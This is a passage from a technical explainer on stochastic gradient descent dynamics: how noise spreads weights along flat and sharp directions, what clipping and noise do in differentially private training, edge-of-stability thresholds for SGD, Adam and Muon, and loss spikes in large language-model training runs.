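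Zhang and colleagues traced the difference between cross-entropy and squared error to the individual examples. Each example's Hessian has one dominant eigenvalue. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the largest dominant eigenvalues also align best with the steep directions of the whole loss surface. Replacing these eigenvalues with their average lowered the exponent for cross-entropy towards 1 but hardly changed it for squared error. The power laws describe single layers, however. The exponent falls in layers closer to the output, and a whole network need not follow one power law.

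The noise in these networks is weakest where the loss surface is flattest, so the constant-noise model overestimates the effect of noise along flat directions for ordinary SGD.

### How far the weights spread

If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the one-weight model predicts that steep directions, which settle quickly, should all have the same spread. Flat directions that have not settled should have a smaller spread, proportional to their curvature.

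Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, had already found something like the second half of this. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on handwritten digits and tracked the 2,500 weights between those layers over ten epochs (passes through the training data). They ranked directions by how much the weights had moved along them, and measured the flatness of each as the width of the region where the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum. For several batch sizes and learning rates, the variance of the weights along a direction was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of this width. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature of the log loss, so the variance grew roughly as the square of that curvature.

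Under constant noise, by contrast, the weights spread most where the surface is flattest, as a particle does in a physical system at a fixed temperature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) treats the reverse pattern in stochastic gradient descent as an anomaly. Feng and Tu attribute that pattern to the minibatches, whose individual loss surfaces are also flat in a flat direction and so push the weights less, and to the weights having too little time to settle. Their theory predicts that the spread varies with only the second power of the width, and they suggest that its simplifications explain the gap between this prediction and the measurements.

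Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute part of the result to the method. They argue that choosing directions from the weights' own path over a limited period creates artefacts, so they used eigenvectors of the Hessian instead. They also found another reason for the small spread of the weights in flat directions.

In practice, training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the errors in its minibatch gradients must add up to zero, because the batches together make up the full dataset. An error in one direction therefore makes later errors in the opposite direction slightly more likely. In a steep direction this hardly matters, because the weight has returned to the minimum before the opposing errors arrive. In a flat direction the weight is still displaced when they arrive,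 so they undo much of the displacement.

In the one-weight model, using each example once per epoch lowers the long-run excess loss much more at flat minima than at sharp ones. With 100 batches per epoch, the excess loss falls from 0.025 to about 0.007 at h = 0.1, but only from 0.026 to 0.022 at h = 1, and it stays at about 0.5 at h = 19. So with this sampling, flatness helps in the long run even under constant noise.

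Kühn and Rosenow put the crossover between the two kinds of direction at a curvature of 3(1 − β)/(ηM), where β is the momentum, η the learning rate and M the number of batches per epoch. They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. After 100 epochs, they recorded the weights for 20 more along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature, with a fixed learning rate of 0.0007, a momentum of 0.9 and 1,000 batches per epoch. These settings put the crossover at about 0.43. The weights kept drifting slowly after the loss had levelled off, so they had to subtract this drift to get a steady spread. The spread was then roughly constant above the crossover, while below it the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.077, against a predicted power of 1. Their formula gives loss fluctuations 62% smaller than an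 equal spread in all 5,000 directions would.

Ignashin and colleagues drew examples with replacement, so later batches did not systematically offset the noise in earlier ones. They started many runs from the same point and measured how far the runs spread apart. One network, trained on handwritten digits, had only 386 weights, which made it small enough to compute the whole Hessian. Across 1,000 runs of this network, the spread levelled off in steep directions and kept growing in nearly flat ones. A small language model trained on a letter-shifting task with Shakespeare's text behaved the same way. Their theory does not predict the overall size of the spread, so these comparisons test only how the spread varies across directions.

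The largest test used a language model with 6.6 million weights trained on Wikipedia text, with 50 runs at each of three learning rates. Along the 20 steepest directions, the variance levelled off at about the same value whatever the curvature, and that value was proportional to the learning rate. One constant, fitted at a learning rate of 0.001, was enough to predict the variances at 0.005 and 0.01 with a median error below 10%. The standard theory, which treats the noise as a continuous random force, gave values about 23% too low at 0.01.

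This is weaker evidence on curvature than it looks, because the 20 eigenvalues ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8. Even if variance were inversely proportional to curvature, it would have varied by only about 20% across them. The model was also barely trained. Its validation loss of 6.63 is equivalent to guessing the next token from about 750 equally likely options. The LeNet measurements cover a much wider range of curvature, so they are better evidence that the spread is equal in steep directions.

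Limited time is enough to explain the small spread in flat directions, since Ignashin and colleagues saw it without any compensation between batches. But the way training draws its batches also matters, because Kühn and Rosenow changed it and got considerably different results.

### Private training as a test

In ordinary training, the noise depends on the data and the current weights, and nobody sets its size directly. Differentially private training adds noise of a known size, equally strong in every direction, so it comes closer to the constant-noise model.

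The aim of this kind of training is to limit how much anyone can learn about a single example from the finished model. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one example, the probability of any given outcome may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes two things in each step of SGD:

1. It computes the gradient of each example separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
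2. It adds Gaussian noise to the combined gradient, with a standard deviation proportional to C, so that the noise hides whatever one example could have contributed.

Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, tested noise and clipping separately. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, once with only noise (a noise scale of 2.4) and once with only clipping (a limit of 1.0). Both settings match private training with ε = 1. With only noise, the model reached the same final test accuracy as with ordinary SGD. Clipping lowered accuracy considerably, slowing progress once gradients grew larger after the first few epochs.

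This result is striking because the noise is much larger than the clipped average gradient. In the standard implementation, with a batch of 1,024 examples, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.0023. Over 11 million weights, the noise vector has a length of nearly 8, while the clipped average gradient has a length of at most 1.

ResNet-18's loss wasn't flat in random directions either. Watson and colleagues moved a trained model 15 units along each of 100 random directions, about 0.0045 per weight, and the loss rose steeply every time. Between two models trained from a shared starting point, also 15 units apart, the loss stayed almost level. They conclude that noise readily pushes the weights off the valley floor and that ordinary gradients bring them back.

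The one-weight model shows what happens when the gradients cannot do this. Suppose clipping limits the restoring gradient to c, while the noise, which training adds after clipping, keeps its full size. Far from the minimum, a step then moves the weight inwards by ηc however far out it is. On average the squared distance changes by about −2ηc|x| + η²σ² per step, and these terms balance when the average distance is

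ησ² / (2c)

The distances follow an exponential distribution, so their mean square is twice the square of their mean. The long-run excess loss is therefore h times the square of the mean distance.

For η = 0.1, σ = 1 and c = 0.05, the average distance from the minimum is 1. At h = 1, the excess loss with clipping is about 1.0, nearly forty times the 0.026 without it. At h = 0.1, where clipping applies only part of the time, the excess loss is about 0.10, compared with 0.025 without clipping. Flatness is an advantage again because the pull towards the minimum no longer increases with curvature, while the loss from a given displacement still does. This gives engineers a reason to combine private training with methods for finding flat regions.

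Clipping slows the return to the minimum even without added noise. At h = 1, a weight that starts 5 units from the minimum takes 44 ordinary steps or 990 clipped steps to come within 0.05 of it.

Watson and colleagues also tested an earlier conjecture that private training does badly because noise misdirects it in the first few epochs. They switched methods partway through training a ResNet-18 and a network of about 50,000 weights, with ε of about 7. Runs that began privately and finished with ordinary SGD reached the same low loss as ordinary runs. In runs that began with ordinary SGD and finished privately, the loss rose to about the level of runs that were private throughout. The one-weight model behaves the same way, because its long-run excess loss does not depend on where the weight started.

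Real clipping is harsher than a simple cap because it acts on each example separately and can change the direction of the average gradient. Watson and colleagues prove that, if clipping shortens every example's gradient, the clipped average's component along the true gradient is at least C(1 − R/2), where C is the clipping threshold and R is the variance of the example gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. Near a minimum the mean is short, so R is large. Once R exceeds 2, the bound no longer guarantees any pull towards the minimum.

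Watson and colleagues gave both runs the same learning rate, but clipped steps are shorter, so a higher learning rate might have recovered some of the clipped run's lost progress. Test accuracy can also stay the same while the loss rises. Their result is evidence that one image classifier can tolerate a good deal of noise when trained without clipping, but it leaves open how much better settings could reduce the damage from clipping.

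Later work on language models has not settled how much of the harm comes from noise and how much from clipping. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to recognise the sentiment of sentences, with clipping alone and with clipping plus noise. Under all four clipping settings, the runs with noise had a higher validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was widest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed. This comparison measures the effect of adding noise to clipped training, and the paper leaves open whether noise or clipping causes the differences in final performance.

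Because the noise shrinks with the limit C, lowering C reduces the long-run loss but means more steps are needed to approach the minimum. In the one-weight model with σ proportional to C, the average distance from the minimum is also proportional to C. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a private language model for the SwiftKey phone keyboard. The model's developers trained it without noise at a range of limits to measure how much clipping alone hurt it, and chose a limit of 0.01.

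## How learning rate and gradient noise set the sharpness that training reaches

The damage from an update depends on the curvature at the current weights. The learning rate limits how sharp this curvature can be, because updates push the weights away from a minimum that is too sharp for the learning rate. Minibatch noise lowers this limit. When sharpness is below the limit, it often rises during training until it reaches the limit.

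### The limit for plain gradient descent

On a parabola with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The weights return to the minimum if this factor is between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/η, the stability threshold. With many weights, the loss behaves like a separate parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with curvature equal to the eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue must be below the threshold.

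With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. In the two-weight network, the minimum at (4, 0.25) has a curvature of about 16, so each step multiplies a small displacement across the valley by −0.61 and the weights return to the minimum. At (5, 0.2) the curvature is about 25 and the factor is −1.5. A run that starts at (5, 0.201) has an initial loss of about 0.00001, but the displacement grows by half at every step, and after 18 steps the loss is 8.3. By then a parabola no longer approximates the valley. The weights swing into a less steep part of it and settle at a minimum with a curvature of 12.8.

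The threshold rules out minima that are too sharp, but it doesn't make gradient descent find the flattest one. Gradient descent left (5, 0.2) because that minimum was unstable, but it would have stayed at (4, 0.25) indefinitely, even though (1, 1) is eight times flatter.

### The limit with minibatch noise

Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E worked out in 2018 how minibatches change the limit, and a later review, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), sets out their argument for a single weight. Suppose that each training example has its own parabola, ½aᵢx², and that all the parabolas have their minimum at x = 0. This is a simple picture of a network large enough to fit every example exactly. Let a be the average of the aᵢ, which is the curvature of the full loss, and let s be their standard deviation, which the review calls the non-uniformity. If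 training draws B examples independently for each batch, one step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

The minimum is stable if this is at most 1. With s = 0 the condition is the same as a ≤ 2/η, and any spread between the examples tightens it. (The variance calculated in the previous section stays finite under the same condition, with s²/B in place of Γ.)

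The batch size can decide whether training converges. Suppose η is 0.1, and one example in ten has a curvature of 100 while the rest have none. The average curvature is 10, half the threshold, and full-batch gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. But s is 30, so with minibatches each step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by 9/B. With batches of 16 this factor is 0.56 and the weight converges. With batches of 8 it is 1.125 and the average squared distance grows. With single examples, nine steps in ten on average don't move the weight, and the other multiplies its distance from the minimum by nine.

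With batches of 8, a typical run still converges, and its distance from the minimum shrinks by about a third per step. The average distance across runs grows because about one batch in five contains two or more of the steep examples and moves the weight farther away, and a few runs draw several such batches close together. So a minimum can fail this test even if the weights stay near it most of the time, with rare large excursions.

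The review describes an experiment that switched from gradient descent to SGD just as training was converging. The weights left the minimum and ended at a different one.

Wu and colleagues removed the need to measure the non-uniformity separately. They measure sharpness by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so that many moderately steep directions count as well as the steepest one. Their argument uses two properties of SGD noise near a minimum with zero loss: its variance is proportional to the loss, and it is concentrated in steep directions. Noise raises the loss, and the higher loss makes the next noise stronger. On average, one step turns a loss of L into at least η²μ‖H‖²L/B, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm and μ measures how strongly the noise lines up with the steep directions. If the factor in front of L is above 1, the loss grows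 exponentially. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)·√(B/μ)

With μ = 1, η = 0.1 and a batch size of 16, the limit on the Hessian's Frobenius norm is 40. A minimum with ten directions of curvature 19 is stable for gradient descent, whose curvature threshold is 20. But the Frobenius norm there is about 60, so under SGD the loss would more than double at every step. SGD could stay at this minimum only with a batch size of at least 37.

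Wu and colleagues tested the escape by training small networks with gradient descent until they nearly converged, then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. Every model reached a region of high loss within ten steps. In larger image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm at the end of training was below the limit, though close to it in some models. The theory covers squared error in networks that can reach zero loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models, which never fit their training text exactly. A similar analysis, *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), finds that SGD tends to select minima whose trace is at most 2/η, whatever the size of the network or the training set.

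### Why sharpness rises to the limit

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent usually brings sharpness close to the stability limit of 2/η. In a phase they called progressive sharpening, the sharpness of their networks rose early in training until it neared this limit. It then hovered there for a long time, at what is called the edge of stability, while the loss went up and down over short periods but fell over longer ones.

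Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, set out an explanation that Damian and colleagues gave for the hovering. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Putting a curvature of 2/η + y into the rule for the parabola gives

x → −(1 + ηy)x

Meanwhile y changes by about

η(α − ½βx²)

per step. Here α is the rate at which going downhill also raises the sharpness, and β measures how quickly sharpness changes from place to place. While x is small, the sharpness rises at the rate ηα. When y becomes positive, the weights start to bounce between the walls of the valley, a little farther each time. A bouncing network has a higher average loss where the walls are steeper, so gradient descent moves it towards places where they are less steep. Once x² is larger than 2α/β, this effect is stronger than α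 and the sharpness falls. When y is negative again, the bouncing dies down and the sharpness starts to rise.

The run from (5, 0.201) shows only the second half of this cycle, in which the sharpness drops. The gradient is zero on the valley floor of the two-weight network, so α is also zero and nothing raises the sharpness again. In a network that is still learning, α is usually positive, so the sharpness returns to the threshold.

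Progressive sharpening does not happen at every learning rate. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, all without preconditioners, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, for 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096. They compared runs by the product of the learning rate and the optimiser's total gain, which is η/(1 − β) for momentum β. At low values of this product, the sharpness ended below its starting level. At middle values, it rose with the learning rate, almost identically for all ten optimisers. It was inversely proportional to the learning rate only at high values, where its level depended on the optimiser. A convolutional network and a small vision transformer went through the same stages, with differently shaped curves. So the network and its data determine the sharpness at lower learning rates, and the learning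 rate limits it only once training is fast enough to reach that limit.

### Smaller batches and momentum

Under SGD the largest eigenvalue levels off below 2/η, and it does so at a lower level when batches are smaller. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding gradient noise to the bouncing. If σ² is the noise variance along the steepest direction and X is the average of x², then X stays constant when

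X = (1 + ηy)²X + η²σ²

The sharpness also has to stay constant, so X must still be 2α/β. Noise now supplies part of the displacement, so the other term has to shrink, and this needs a negative y. Solving for small ηy gives

y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α)

Halving the batch size doubles σ², which doubles how far the sharpness sits below 2/η. Liao and colleagues report that the measured gaps agreed with the formula for three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. In this mechanism, noise makes the solution flatter by an amount that depends on how strongly training pushes the sharpness up.

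In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano proposed batch sharpness, which is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In their SGD runs, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there, even with small batches. By the second-order formula, a gradient step leaves the loss unchanged when the curvature along it is 2/η, so a typical step at that point doesn't reduce the loss even on the batch that produced it, apart from higher-order effects.

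Restarting a run from a saved point with a slightly higher learning rate tests whether it is at the edge of stability. If it is, the loss jumps suddenly, and the run then settles at a lower sharpness. A jagged loss curve alone is not enough evidence, because noise also makes the loss fluctuate in flat regions where sharpness is far below the threshold.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, used this test on SGD with momentum. On full batches, momentum raises the threshold to 2(1 + β)/η, as in the previous section's example, where it rose from 20 to 38. With large batches, batch sharpness settled near this level. But with batches of 16 or fewer, on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, it settled near 2(1 − β)/η, which is 19 times lower when β is 0.9. This happens because momentum repeats each noisy displacement over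 later steps, which makes the effective step size η/(1 − β) under heavy noise. Much ordinary CIFAR-10 training falls between the two levels. Momentum can therefore raise or lower the sharpness a run reaches, depending on the batch size.

### Adam and language models

With Adam, the threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness of the loss after the weights are rescaled in the same way as the update. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that in full-batch training it settles at (2/η)·(1 + β)/(1 − β), where η is the learning rate and β is Adam's momentum setting. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at that level.

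The table gives the levels for η = 0.1 and momentum of 0.9.

| Method | What settles | Level | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, full batch | Largest eigenvalue | 2/η | 20 |
| SGD | Batch sharpness | 2/η | 20 |
| SGD with momentum, small batches | Batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 2 |
| SGD with momentum, large batches | Batch sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 38 |
| Adam, full batch | Preconditioned sharpness | (2/η)·(1 + β)/(1 − β) | 380 |

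The value for Adam is not comparable with the others, because it refers to a rescaled loss surface.

In language models, the learning rate normally rises during a warm-up, stays level and then decays. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) finds that preconditioned sharpness falls during the warm-up, stays at the threshold while the learning rate is constant, and rises again during the decay. For the published checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with seven billion weights, the paper measures a stand-in for sharpness that takes less computation. This measure fell quickly at the start of training, then rose throughout the rest. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also reports a move from sharp to flatter regions early on. Whether training appears to favor flatter or sharper regions therefore depends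 on which part of the run is measured.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the true loss with its second-order approximation and simulated further training at various multiples of the actual learning rate. They first had to deal with negative curvature, meaning directions in which the loss surface bends downwards, because the approximate loss falls without limit in those directions and the simulation diverges at any learning rate, while real training stays stable. They found negative curvature throughout pre-training, so these models were never strictly at a minimum, but it was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature.

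With that effect removed, the simulation at most checkpoints was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Real training barely changed when the learning rate was increased by the same amount. Runs were not at the edge of stability if their learning rate had become small, for example after decay, or if their batch size was below a critical value.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They trained a model with 150 million weights on three billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and conclude that most training is at the edge whatever the batch size. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the edge. Cai and colleagues changed only the learning rate, while Meterez and colleagues also changed the batch size and found that at small and medium sizes the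 danger comes from noise, as in the case with one steep example in ten. A run's average curvature can leave room for a higher learning rate even when the run can tolerate very little extra noise in its batches. The limit set by noise is more relevant to outsized gradients, because a bad batch is an extreme case of a noisy one.

The two papers also treat the second-order approximation differently. Meterez and colleagues leave out the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature. Their approximation predicted the real loss well for 5 to 10% of total training time when it started late in the run, but failed almost immediately when it started early. Conclusions about the threshold are therefore firmer for later in training.

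### Private training and Muon

Differentially private training clips gradients and adds noise to them. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* compares ordinary and private training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Training used full batches, so the only noise was what was added for privacy. With gradient descent and learning rates whose stability thresholds were 20, 50, 80 and 110, private training mostly ended at lower sharpness than ordinary training, and the gap was widest where the noise was strongest. But at the largest learning rates with the weakest privacy, the sharpness approached the threshold and sometimes went above it.

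Clipping can explain both results. It slows training, so the sharpness has less time to rise, and the paper suggests that longer private runs might become as sharp as ordinary ones or sharper. Clipping also shortens the steps without changing the learning rate, so the weights may be able to stay where the curvature is above 2/η. With Adam, private runs usually stayed below the threshold, and larger learning rates led to sharper solutions, the reverse of the usual relationship. These experiments used one small network and one clipping limit, so they show that the ordinary rule can fail in private training but not how it fails in general.

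Muon, an optimiser that many developers now use for language models, breaks the rule in another way. It replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular directions but roughly equal singular values. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived the equivalent preconditioner and trained a small network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using full batches and a momentum of 0.9. The preconditioned sharpness rose well above 3.8/η, the threshold for that momentum, yet training did not diverge. The researchers suspect that Muon's steps point away from the steepest directions of the rescaled surface, but they did not test this.

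Another explanation is that the preconditioned Hessian gives the wrong measure of sharpness for Muon. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalised sharpness as the greatest curvature along any step of length 1, where the optimiser determines how length is measured. For plain gradient descent, this is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For Muon-type methods, a step's length is the largest singular value of the matrix it adds to the weights. Under this definition, sharpness rises and then oscillates around or above 2/η for these methods too.

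Even so, 2/η is a weaker limit for them than for gradient descent. When the curvature of a quadratic loss exceeds this limit, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that an optimiser behaves this way on every quadratic loss only if it measures length in the ordinary way, up to a linear rescaling. Otherwise, some losses have several thresholds, each for a different direction. In one of their examples with two weights, the first threshold is at a learning rate of 4/3 and the second at 2. Between these rates, training converges from about a third of starting directions and diverges from others, so whether the weights return to the minimum depends on the direction in which they were pushed off it.

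Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models of 22 million to one billion weights using Muon without momentum and found that generalised sharpness still settled near 2/η. When gradient descent on a parabola reaches the point where steps stop lowering the loss, successive steps are exact opposites. With Muon, successive steps were nearly at right angles at that point, so the weights were not simply bouncing back and forth. Minibatch noise explains part of this difference, and larger batches brought the steps closer to opposites. In the smaller models, raising the learning rate partway through training first raised the loss, but the validation loss could end up lower after the usual learning-rate decay.

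### Whether noise steers training towards flat regions

The effects of noise described so far mostly rule out sharp minima or keep sharpness below its upper limit. A stronger claim is that noise leads SGD to the flatter of two minima even when both are stable. The best-known argument for this claim models SGD as a particle that random kicks push over the barrier between minima.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, derive how long this takes. Suppose a pass of height ΔL separates a minimum from the next valley. Let H be the curvature at the minimum along the way out and K the strength of the downward curvature at the top of the pass. The average time to escape is then

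(2π/K) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · (q/H + (1 − q)/K) ]

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With B = 1, η = 0.1, ΔL = 1, K = 10 and q = ½, the exponent is 2 at a minimum with H = 10 and 11 at one with H = 1. SGD takes about 8,000 times as long to leave the flat one. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, by contrast, it would take only about three times as long. The difference comes from the assumption that SGD's noise is proportional to the curvature, which leaves it too weak to climb out of a flat valley.

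The formula's predictions closely fitted simulated escapes, but it assumes that the noise is small and that the weights settle around the minimum before they leave. The ten-step escapes that Wu and colleagues observed do not fit these assumptions. The theory also requires a barrier between minima. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nearly level paths connect many minima of large networks, but their analysis treats movement along strictly flat paths as negligible. In the two-weight network, (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) lie on the same valley floor, with no barrier between them.

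At a small learning rate η, SGD roughly minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. The loss is constant along the valley floor, so only the second term can move the weights there. With target outputs of 0.9 and 1.1, this term is proportional to the sharpness, as in the previous section. SGD therefore drifts slowly towards (1, 1), whereas gradient descent without noise would stay where it was. Damian, Ma and Lee proved in 2021 that SGD with noisy labels is biased towards flat global minima.

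Xu and colleagues point out that earlier results of this kind cover only networks with a single output. In those networks, stronger gradient noise goes with greater sharpness. They study a linear network, a chain of weight matrices multiplied together, that learns a linear rule with several outputs from noisy labels. They prove that every minimum of the modified loss has the same Hessian eigenvalues, whatever the starting weights. These eigenvalues depend only on the inputs, the rule and the covariance of the label noise. The minima are the flattest solutions available only if the noise is equally strong in all outputs and uncorrelated between them. Otherwise the trace of the Hessian grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, at least as fast as the square root of this ratio and at most in proportion to it.

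A two-layer network that copies two inputs to two outputs through two hidden units shows where the sharpness comes from. The label noise has variance 100 for output 1 and 1 for output 2. The flattest solution sets all four weights along the two direct paths to 1, and its Hessian trace is 8. But the second layer also has a weight from hidden unit 2 to output 1. This weight is zero, but its gradient is noisy because it is the large error in output 1 multiplied by the activity of hidden unit 2. SGD reduces this noise by shrinking the incoming weight of hidden unit 2 to about 0.38, which makes the unit less active. The unit's outgoing weight to output 2 then has to grow to about 2.7 to keep that output correct. This raises the trace to 18.7, more than twice the minimum, and the extra sharpness comes from the path to the output with the cleaner labels.

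Xu and colleagues found the same tendency outside linear networks. Fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers all reached sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The effect levelled off at very uneven noise, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the sharpening, so noise caused it there. They suggest that the noise in language modelling is very uneven, because common function words are often easier to predict than nouns, but they did not measure this in a language model.

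The theorem describes where training ends up in the limit of a small learning rate, not how it gets there. It cannot explain the edge of stability, and Xu and colleagues expect that a very large learning rate might suppress the sharpening. This fits with the stability results, since training can't stay at a solution whose sharpness is above the threshold, however little the gradient fluctuates there. The learning rate and batch size rule out the sharpest solutions. Among the rest, noise favours those with small gradient fluctuations, and whether these are also flat depends on the data.

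### The margin for an outsized step

The earlier calculation of the damage from a wrong label applies to a run at the edge of stability, where the curvature is as high as the learning rate allows. In the two-weight network, a step on one example whose label is wrong by B moves the output by ηBλ + η²B². At the stability threshold ηλ is 2, so the output moves by about 2B and the excess loss is about 2B², whatever the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduces the damage at first, but the benefit disappears if the sharpness then rises to the new threshold.

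With η = 0.1, one step on a label of 2 instead of 1 raises the loss by 0.022 from the minimum at (1, 1). From the minimum at (4.4, 0.227), where the curvature is 19.4 and the threshold is 20, a step on the same wrong label raises it by 1.9. Recovery is also slower near the threshold. On a parabola, a step removes the whole displacement when the curvature is half the threshold, but only a tenth of it at 95% of the threshold. In the two-weight network, the loss takes five ordinary steps to fall from 1.9 to 0.22. The weights then settle at a minimum with a curvature of about 17, so the feedback that holds a run at the edge of stability also limits the effect of the bad step, though it doesn't reduce the initial jump.

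2B² is a worst case for plain SGD, because real batches average over many examples and adaptive optimisers shorten unusually long steps. The margin can also widen during a run. Cai and colleagues found that models were no longer at the edge of stability once the learning rate was small enough. At that stage, a bad gradient causes a shorter step, and the weights are further from instability.

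## Loss spikes and gradient clipping in large training runs

Logs from large training runs only partly fit the idea that flatness determines how well training copes with bad updates. If flatness did determine this, the loss would spike when an outsized gradient reached weights in a steep region, and skipping the offending batch would prevent the spike. But the weights and the optimiser often seem to have been unstable before the spike. Researchers have found several ways a run can become unstable, and most of them involve curvature, though not always the curvature that a flat minimum limits.

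### Spikes in published training logs

The developers of the 70-billion-weight language model in *K2-V2* have since trained a family of six open models, with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts the loss spikes in all six with one rule. Each training step gets a score, which is the difference between its loss and a running median, divided by the typical fluctuation at that stage. A spike begins when the score passes 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. Engineers often restart a run from a checkpoint (a saved copy) after a spike, so the count also covers the discarded stretches of training.

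| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Most spikes are short. In the first phase of training the 375B model, half lasted four steps or fewer. In one narrow spike, the loss went from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. In a wide one, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers rolled training back about 2,100 steps, and no spike occurred when they reran that stretch.

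The order of the data can't be the whole cause of the spikes. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batches at every step, with the same peak learning rate, but one had 226 spikes and the other 33. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because spikes are measured relative to each model's own fluctuations, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

The learning rate seems to matter more. The 70B model's rate decayed throughout training, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The 0.9B model's rate also decayed, and 91% of its spikes came that early. The other runs kept the peak rate until the end of pre-training, and 43% to 67% of their spikes came in the first 40%, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. The K2 developers suspect the constant learning rate as a cause of spikes. Curvature would explain this, since lowering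 the rate raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable, but smaller steps also reduce the harm from almost any other cause.

Gradient length was of little use for predicting loss spikes in advance. In the 375B model, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient length over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike (1.9 times in phase 1, 1.8 times in phase 2). Gradient lengths 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive power. The developers note that the late rise may be part of the spike itself.

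Engineers mostly respond to how long a spike lasts. For the 375B model, an automatic monitor restarted training from a checkpoint if ten losses in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, so a single bad step didn't trigger a restart. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report by the Ling team at Ant Group on a model with 290 billion weights, found that brief spikes did little harm, while long ones sometimes reduced benchmark scores to nearly random. When the team detected a spike, they skipped the update and put its data back into later batches at random. If the spike persisted, they lowered the learning rate for that step. They report that benchmark scores then improved more steadily, and a comparison of the training loss before and after they adopted this procedure supports this. The comparison doesn't show whether skipping updates or lowering the learning rate helped.

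### The catapult

In 2020 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described a kind of loss spike that can occur without bad data, which they called the catapult mechanism. The run from (5, 0.201) in the previous section was an example. It started in a valley too steep for its learning rate, and its loss climbed before the weights settled in a flatter region.

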